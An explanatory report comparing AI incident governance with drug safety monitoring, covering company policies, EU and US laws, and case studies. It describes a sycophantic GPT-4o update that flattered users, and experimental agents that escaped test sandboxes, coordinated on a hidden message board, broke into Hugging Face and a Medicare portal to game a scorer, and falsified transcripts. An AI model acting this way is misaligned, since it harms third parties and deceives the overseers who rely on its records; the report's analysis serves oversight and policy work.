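Anthropic publishes the most about this. The chief executive and the officer must promptly send each approved Risk Report to the board and the trust, with the internal feedback on it. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees can't directly hold company stock, according to *Fortune*'s account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public. Trustees can ask for an outside review of a report, and must approve the reviewers.

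Most of this outside review happens after the release decision. Outside reviewers receive a report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment, and the model may be in use by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require it. A full outside review is required only if the report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version.

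Anthropic's employees can report possible violations of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the responsible scaling officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports, whether or not the company found them justified. The company promises to protect employees who make reports from retaliation. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also describes an emergency channel for harmful uses of its services and a forum for general safety suggestions.

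OpenAI lets any employee propose that it publish an incident. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, take longer. The Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, and the process as described lets an employee who loses appeal to senior leadership but not to the board.

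OpenAI must show the board committee any material changes to its governance framework. For the EU, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the risks. But the framework doesn't specify which official reports problems with a released model to the board, or how often. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't describe a reporting line from the company's councils to the board of its parent, Alphabet.

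OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

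Nearly all these arrangements are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. Anthropic's policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026, less than three years after the first.

### What the law requires

The table compares the main legal duties. The EU's AI Act states its duties broadly, and a 2025 code of practice fills in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, refused.

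| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed if training took over 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
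| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | The code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
| Whistleblowers | The EU's general whistleblower directive applies | Protects staff who handle critical safety risks; large developers need an anonymous channel | General state employment law |
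| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York revenue threshold and deadline come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Anthropic already promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review does not cover whether its judgements were right.

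The deadlines look strict compared with the 15 days that drug companies get, but they apply to far fewer events. A drug company must report even a single hospital stay. California's "critical safety incidents" include injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Fatal medical advice from a chatbot to one patient probably wouldn't count. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and can include one death or serious harm to one person's health.

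The company is also the first to judge whether an event qualifies. Under OpenAI's framework, staff investigate a possible incident and then check it against the legal criteria. So, as with judging how serious a side effect is, someone with a stake in the answer can decide whether the law's deadline applies.

Penalties differ even more than deadlines. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

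#### Whistleblowers

California protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously within the company, update them monthly on their reports, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly.

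This gives safety staff a way to report to the authorities, as EU law does for the QPPV. But the QPPV must tell regulators about anything relevant to a drug's safety, while the Californian employee has only a protected right to speak about a few extreme dangers. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a problem would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

### Does any law require an independent safety officer?

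The American laws don't appear to require that safety staff be independent of commercial staff. California makes large developers publish a framework describing, among other things, their internal governance, but lets them choose the structure. A company could comply even with its safety staff under the head of sales, as long as it described the arrangement truthfully. An audit like the one in Illinois could reveal that a company wasn't following its framework, but wouldn't make the company adopt a good one.

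The EU code suggests having a board committee or another independent body oversee systemic risk, and making a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring the company's risk management. The code says this executive shouldn't also be in charge of business activities that create the risk, such as research and product development.

This part of the EU code doesn't mention sales, perhaps because it reflects a view that the main danger in AI comes from the people racing to build the next model. Anthropic would have trouble meeting it if the company assigned the EU role to a responsible scaling officer who was also its chief science officer. Anthropic could give the role to somebody else, or argue that its own structure works as well, since the arrangement in the code is one accepted way to comply.

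Stein and Dunlop had recommended a similar role in 2024, in which a senior staff member with a support team would be accountable for risks after release. Their proposal was specifically about monitoring, whereas the code's executive deals with risk at every stage and could easily spend most of their time on tests before release.

None of these laws gives such an officer the authority to stop a model. Under the code, companies should not go ahead when they judge the risks unacceptable, and should restrict or withdraw a model if necessary, but they make that judgement themselves. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal under the AI Act. Drug law divides power in much the same way, except that a drug regulator has already approved the product, while the Commission may not look closely at a model until something has gone wrong.

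### Does EU law cover models still in testing?

The first big dispute about the AI Act concerns incidents during model testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office then sent both companies requests for information. The office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

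*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act doesn't reach these incidents because it exempts research. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition doesn't fit an agent that escaped from a closed test, even though the agent attacked a real company.

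A voluntary code can't override an exemption in the Act. The best argument on the other side is that the code explicitly applies the duty to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before it goes on the market. This makes good sense as policy, since a model that can break into other companies is dangerous before anyone sells it. But the Commission's position looks especially weak for the OpenAI model that did most of the damage, because 日本時事新聞 reports that the company never planned to release it.

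The Commission may not need to win this argument, because its requests also covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, all of which matter for models already on sale. It could examine whether the incidents exposed weaknesses in the safeguards for released models without claiming that the Act governs every laboratory test.

Monitoring that begins only at release misses risks from models that developers are already using internally. Drug law avoids a similar gap by requiring companies to report serious unexpected reactions in clinical trials, long before a medicine goes on sale. California partly closes the gap for AI by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. OpenAI's governance framework accordingly covers some internal uses in which a model might get around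 human oversight.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month, though the decision might slip into January. Opening a case wouldn't mean that either company had broken the law.

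## When have warnings about AI systems been overridden, missed or reported late?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its testers felt that something was off. This is the closest AI counterpart to a company selling a drug despite a warning. Sales had less to do with two incidents in 2026, in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into other organisations' computers during internal training or testing. OpenAI took weeks to notice one of the break-ins. Before the other, its staff saw several warnings but didn't connect them.

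All three cases come from OpenAI, partly because it has published a lot about its failures. Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model used through ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful and delusional ideas.

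#### What the testers noticed

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. The automated tests looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of other users.

The warning came from in-house experts who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

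OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false claims, but mainly to track progress.

The company launched because the numbers were good, despite a few experts' unease. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

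Users' approval helped the model pass its review, but it was weaker evidence than it looked, because people tend to like being agreed with and so may prefer a sycophantic model. OpenAI had also used approval in training, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

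#### The rollback

OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode lasted about five days, whereas Merck took four and a half years to withdraw rofecoxib after the first clear warning. OpenAI had an older version ready and could switch everyone to it from its own servers, which made admitting the mistake relatively easy. Its faster response therefore doesn't necessarily show better judgement than Merck's.

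OpenAI also explained itself quickly. Within a week of the launch it published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, and its longer account of 2 May described the testers' doubts. But the company hadn't announced the update beforehand, because it expected the changes to be subtle. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had started to praise everything they wrote had no easy way to find out why.

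OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to announce even small updates, and it planned to let volunteers try some versions early. Its most important promise was to treat bad behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was experts' impressions and users liked the model. This would have changed the outcome in April if OpenAI had applied it. But OpenAI didn't specify how worried a tester has to be for a launch to be blocked, and it didn't give testers the power to block one themselves.

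#### Was it commercial pressure?

OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue or a deadline. But users' approval is a commercial measure as well as a measure of quality, since people who like a chatbot are more likely to keep using it and pay for it. The testers who raised doubts were experienced model designers close to development, while the case for launching came from customers' reactions. The Japanese health ministry's worry about commercial influence on scientific judgement fits this case quite well.

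But the warning was much weaker than those in the drug cases. Bayer had seven reports of a specific and dangerous kind of muscle damage, while OpenAI's testers had a feeling that nobody had quite put into words. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they usually do, always deferring to them would block many harmless updates.

### The Medicare breach

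On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords. If the agent saw none of these, the direct harm was probably small.

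It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office, and the delay had three different causes.

OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for up to 54 days. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Hugging Face break-in in July probably prompted that search, and without it the breach might never have been discovered. This was a failure to detect the breach, because nobody is known to have seen a warning and dismissed it.

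OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before telling Australia, which is harder to excuse. It could have sent a short preliminary warning, though it may have needed time to work out what the agent had done and was probably investigating other incidents too. A drug company would have had 15 days to report a serious, unexpected reaction, even if it didn't yet know whether the drug was responsible. OpenAI also published a long report on the Hugging Face break-in during those 29 days.

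The dates alone can't show what caused the delay. An embarrassed company has a motive to delay bad news, especially during another scandal, but slow checking or confusion about who should contact the Australian government could have had the same effect.

The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last nine days of the delay. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, the agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

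OpenAI's choice of address contributed to this. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox where such tips are treated as routine. The more important fact was that an AI agent had exploited the vulnerability on its own. The information had reached the right organisation in a form that made it look less urgent, as happens when a side effect is filed under a vague term.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure of the breach had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, and the incident may have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Albanese's complaint was fair, although the government could have learned about the breach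 a week sooner if someone had checked the inbox and passed the email on.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing whether its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had intended to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other.

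#### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes several earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. The on-call staff traced it to a hacking test and noticed that the agents were using a message board. They advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary.

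On 5 July, after an internal software store had crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

By then, OpenAI had known about forbidden internet access for more than six weeks. But according to its report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board in early July or realise how significant the agents' communication was. Different people had seen different parts of the problem. This resembles Roche's unassessed reports more than Merck's handling of the deaths in its dementia trials.

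Even so, the failure to detect was only part of the problem. On 27 June people saw the warning, understood part of it and let the test continue. Restarting the tests two days after discovering a serious compromise also looks hasty, at least in hindsight. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so stopping the test would not have lost it any sales of that model. It would have delayed the research, and people who want to finish an experiment can have reasons to play down a warning even when no sales are at stake. There is no direct evidence that anyone did so here.

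#### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

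OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. Axios reports that agents in some earlier runs received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment. One copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate and got credit for solving the task.

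The investigators also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people, but a safety team would use the same transcripts as evidence of what had happened. Drug monitors deal with careless and biased reporters, but the drug itself can't alter a patient's records.

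Wijk and colleagues could see over a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They worked at the company for only six days and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the incidents during training in May or OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of who saw the early warnings and what they decided comes from OpenAI alone.

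#### Disclosure and new rules

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer. After an alert about its own systems on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public a day later.

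That was fast, and much faster than in Australia. But the victim already knew it had a problem, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet for long.

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, responders let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. The new policy reverses the burden of proof, so responders need a good reason to let a test continue. David Graham wanted a similar change in how the FDA judged the risks of drugs.

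OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made this claim when it already knew the details of the attack, and agents that hid their reasoning would be harder to catch.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He blames a culture that he says puts growth ahead of safety, and accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing his investigation.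 No court has ruled on these allegations.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports.

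Pusateri's point only partly helps OpenAI. If every major lab knows that its models may escape from tests, OpenAI isn't unusually careless, but an escape is also easier to foresee.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The distinction matters for the comparison with medicines because a company that ignores warnings needs someone with the authority to overrule it, while a company that misses them needs better monitoring and clearer rules on whom to tell. OpenAI's report contains some evidence of both.

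Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, because an agent opening one forbidden web page is a much smaller problem than 700 agents attacking a company.

### How well do these cases match the drug cases?

| Case | Warning before the harm | Who saw it | Decision | When outsiders learned |
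|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers felt the model was slightly off | In-house experts and the people who approved the launch | Launch | OpenAI explained the problem within a week of launch |
| Medicare breach | None that anyone at OpenAI seems to have noticed | Nobody known | None | 83 days after the breach |
| Hugging Face break-in | Forbidden internet access in May, an alert in June, a compromised system in July | An internal team, then on-call staff and incident responders | Continue the test in June, fix the known holes and restart in July | Nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began |

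Only the GPT-4o update involved a product already in customers' hands. It supports the comparison with medicines fairly well, because people inside the company had doubts before the launch and the company gave more weight to evidence of the product's popularity. But the harm lasted days, and nobody has published a count of the people affected, so its scale can't be compared with that of rofecoxib.

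In the Hugging Face break-in, as at Roche, information about harm stayed with people who didn't pass it on or didn't recognise its importance, but the break-in provides little evidence about pressure from sales. The Medicare breach shows that a company can know about an incident for weeks without telling the victim, though it isn't a case of anyone overriding a safety warning.

Lawsuits over ChatGPT may eventually provide closer matches. Boone reports that at least eight states sued OpenAI before California did. Those states allege that the chatbot harms children, gives adults dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

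Lawsuits could also change what we know about the three cases above, as they did with Merck and Bayer. Most of the evidence on OpenAI's decisions still comes from OpenAI. If its internal messages showed that someone had argued for stopping the tests in June and been overruled to keep a project on schedule, the Hugging Face break-in would look much more like the rofecoxib case.

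## Would drug-style incident reporting work for AI?

Drug-style reporting could reveal recurring AI harms that people notice, especially if developers also disclosed how much people use their models. It would work less well against deliberate misuse, because people who misuse AI don't report themselves, and it can't warn of a disaster that happens only once. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, since laws requiring reports about AI are new and cover few events.

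### Four proposals

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes five practices from drug safety for AI in healthcare. Hospitals and developers would keep evaluating a system after its approval, using data from other places and later dates. Anyone who came into contact with the system could report a problem, and reports would use standard terms, as drug reports do. Investigators would look for the cause of each error. Each system would come with a document listing its known harms and how often they occur.

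In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) pay more attention to incentives. They compared 11 existing reporting systems, including ones for vaccines, aviation and data breaches. They recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events, while letting users and other businesses report lesser harms voluntarily. Where possible, reports would go through existing channels, so a failure in an AI medical device would be reported to the FDA.

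*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study requested by California's governor, recommends a similar mix of compulsory and voluntary reports. Gailmard and Spence helped write it, so it isn't independent support for their plan. It also suggests that developers could be exempt from some compulsory reporting if they test a model enough before release and publish a summary. That seems unwise, because the main reason to monitor a model after release is that tests miss rare harms.

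Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose systems that collect reports from the public. Each system would cover one AI product, pool reports over time, and prompt action when a pattern emerged. In one hospital system they studied, clinicians' comments showed that an AI tool for writing up appointments tended to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

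| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balendran and colleagues | Patients, clinicians, hospitals, developers and others | Suspected harms from healthcare AI | Public software-bug trackers, or a private database for sensitive data |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Developers must, others may | Severe events first, lesser harms voluntarily | A central government office, which passes reports to the relevant agency |
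| Bommasani and colleagues | Developers must, users may | A tightly defined set of harms at first | Government agencies with relevant expertise |
| Dai and colleagues | Anyone the product affects | Bad experiences with that product | The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body |

The proposals differ most on who runs the system. A developer can check reports against its own records and fix the model, but it can also ignore the reports or keep its findings to itself. An outside body can put pressure on the developer, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. UberCheats, an outside auditing tool mentioned by Dai and colleagues, no longer exists.

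They also warn against handling every report separately. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted. An AI company could likewise answer 10,000 reports without noticing that they all described the same problem.

### What counts as an incident?

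Drug companies have a fairly clear test, since a hospital stay makes a reaction serious whatever the drug. AI has no agreed equivalent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports and submissions, includes near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident mostly requires actual harm, while California's covers harm plus a few dangerous events that haven't hurt anyone.

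These differences have already affected a major case, the Hugging Face break-in. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. So hundreds of agents could attack another company without triggering a duty to report it to the state.

Gailmard and colleagues also want to start with a narrow definition, but theirs would probably have covered the attack because it includes security breaches. A definition can cover only a few types of event without requiring that somebody gets hurt. "A model gained unauthorised access to an outside computer" is easy to check, and the company doesn't have to estimate the damage first.

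It is less clear how to count incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete applications on a live US visa website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The State Department processed none of the applications. They could count as one incident or 20, and Sidhu and colleagues leave such questions open. It would be sensible to file one report per cause and include the number of occurrences. But companies often don't know the cause at first, and a company that wanted a better record could merge unrelated failures into one report.

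#### The minimum report

An AI incident report could require at least four elements, as a drug report does: a reporter, an affected person or organisation, a suspected harm and a model. Balendran and colleagues would also ask for the version, the hardware and software, and the sequence of events leading up to the error.

Patients can usually read a medicine's name off the packet, but chatbot users may not know which version of the model they used. A reporting button inside the chat could add the version to the report automatically. Someone harmed by another person's use of AI has no chat to report from, so the reporting system should also accept reports that don't name a model.

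### Deadlines and follow-up

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an event, so they do little about events it hasn't noticed. If the Medicare breach had qualified for a 15-day deadline, OpenAI's warning to Australia would have come about two weeks earlier, but the deadline wouldn't have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

Deadlines vary by industry. Gailmard and colleagues note that American developers of automated driving systems must report crashes within a day. Very short deadlines produce incomplete reports, but that's acceptable if companies must update them. Under the European Commission's AI reporting template, for example, companies give the likely cause at first and the confirmed cause in the final report, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

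Investigating a report is in some ways easier for AI than for drugs. Doctors sometimes test whether a drug caused a reaction by giving it again, which can be dangerous. Balendran and colleagues compare this test to repeating the conditions in which an AI error occurred. Developers can repeat those conditions without hurting anyone, and can change one part of the system at a time to find the cause.

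Repeating a question once isn't enough, because a model can answer it differently each time. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts, a single repeat will almost certainly produce a safe one. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 600 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer at least once.

Some harms also build up over many conversations. Dai and colleagues describe Reddit posts about severe mental health crises that ChatGPT seemed to cause. Many of these crises had been developing for weeks. Rerunning one answer wouldn't reproduce such a crisis, and a transcript can't show what happened to the person afterwards. An investigator would need the full conversation history and, ideally, permission to contact the user or their family.

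GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident. The developer may therefore be the only organisation that examines the evidence thoroughly, as drug companies often were.

### How AI models differ from medicines

#### Versions

Drugs stay much the same for years, which gives reports time to accumulate. Developers may update a chatbot several times a year, so analysts need to find patterns within weeks. Treating each version as a new product may leave them with too few reports to show a pattern, while combining all versions can hide a bad update. They should probably do both and compare the results.

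#### Open-ended uses

General-purpose models have no equivalent of a drug label, which lists approved uses and known side effects, and people use them for purposes as different as help with tax returns and comfort after a breakup.

Balendran and colleagues want healthcare AI to come with a document like a drug label, which sorts side effects by frequency. The lowest category is "very rare", which means fewer than one user in 10,000. If an AI label applied this scale to answers instead of users, a "very rare" harm could occur almost 100,000 times a day with a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day. An AI label would therefore need to give the expected number of cases as well as the rate.

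#### Misuse

People who write scam emails with a model won't report it, so reports have to come from victims, banks and the police, who often don't know which model was involved.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies an incident as misuse rather than malfunction if someone used a system against its provider's stated purpose, even if the system worked as designed. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Retraining might stop a model from giving bad medical advice, while stopping a scammer may require closing their account. The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, whose stated purpose may exclude very little.

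Measuring trends in misuse is harder still. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tried to determine whether AI-related cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more common relative to people's exposure to them, but couldn't tell in either case. Attackers don't say how often they try, and failed attacks go unreported.

#### People who never used the model

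AI can also harm people who never chose to use it. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a former California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her other romantic partners. People tracked this way may never discover that a system was used. Drugs can harm people who didn't take them too, as thalidomide harmed unborn children, but the mothers knew what they had taken.

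Reporting forms should cover everyone affected by an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template focuses on harmed users, while a framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also covers groups such as children and businesses.

#### Published models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting systems should cover published models and AI agents, not just the products of frontier developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The models' developers would have no logs of such an attack. Companies that host published models could at least report downloads and queries, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest.

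### Counting how much people use a model

Developers of hosted models have the figure that drug databases lack, which is how much people use the product.

Mengesha and colleagues use the example of chatbots and self-harm to show how useful it is. They wanted to know how many American conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm ended with the chatbot encouraging the user, or failing to discourage them. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and had published data on how well its models responded. The researchers applied these figures to the estimated number of American chatbot users.

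| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

Chatbots were apparently becoming safer per relevant conversation, but the total harm still grew, so a count of harmful conversations alone would make them look increasingly dangerous.

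News reports gave a very different impression. The number of matching American entries in the OECD's incident monitor rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025, so most of the increase came from extra coverage.

These estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots and their users resemble OpenAI's. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. Even so, a few figures from one developer were much more informative than the news databases. Regulators could ask every large developer for the same figures in a standard form.

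#### Privacy

Developers can publish totals without revealing anyone's conversations. Investigating an individual case is more intrusive, because someone may have to read what a suicidal user told a chatbot in confidence. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information anyway.

Balendran and colleagues suggest letting only designated investigators see the real records, or using artificial records that resemble them. Restricted access seems better for rare harms, since artificial records could lose the unusual detail that explains what went wrong. Neither approach helps if the developer has agreed not to keep a customer's data.

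### A worked example: 40 reports after an update

Suppose a company updates its chatbot. Over the next month it receives 40 reports that the chatbot told someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine.

The 40 reports are enough reason for the company to investigate, but they don't establish that the update caused the problem. Some may describe one conversation that a user posted online, and in others the chatbot may only have suggested asking a doctor about stopping. Even if the company reads them all and finds 40 separate, genuine cases, compared with 20 in the month before the update, that increase would not by itself show that the update doubled the danger.

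The answer depends on how much people used the chatbot.

| | Conversations before | Conversations after | Reports per 10 million, before | Reports per 10 million, after | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use stayed the same | 200 million | 200 million | 1 | 2 | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.4) |
| Use quadrupled | 200 million | 800 million | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) |

With the same 40 reports, the reporting rate doubled in the first case and halved in the second. For small counts like these, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately √(1/20 + 1/40), or 0.27, so the 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by 1.7 to the ratio multiplied by 1.7. Neither interval includes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for either change.

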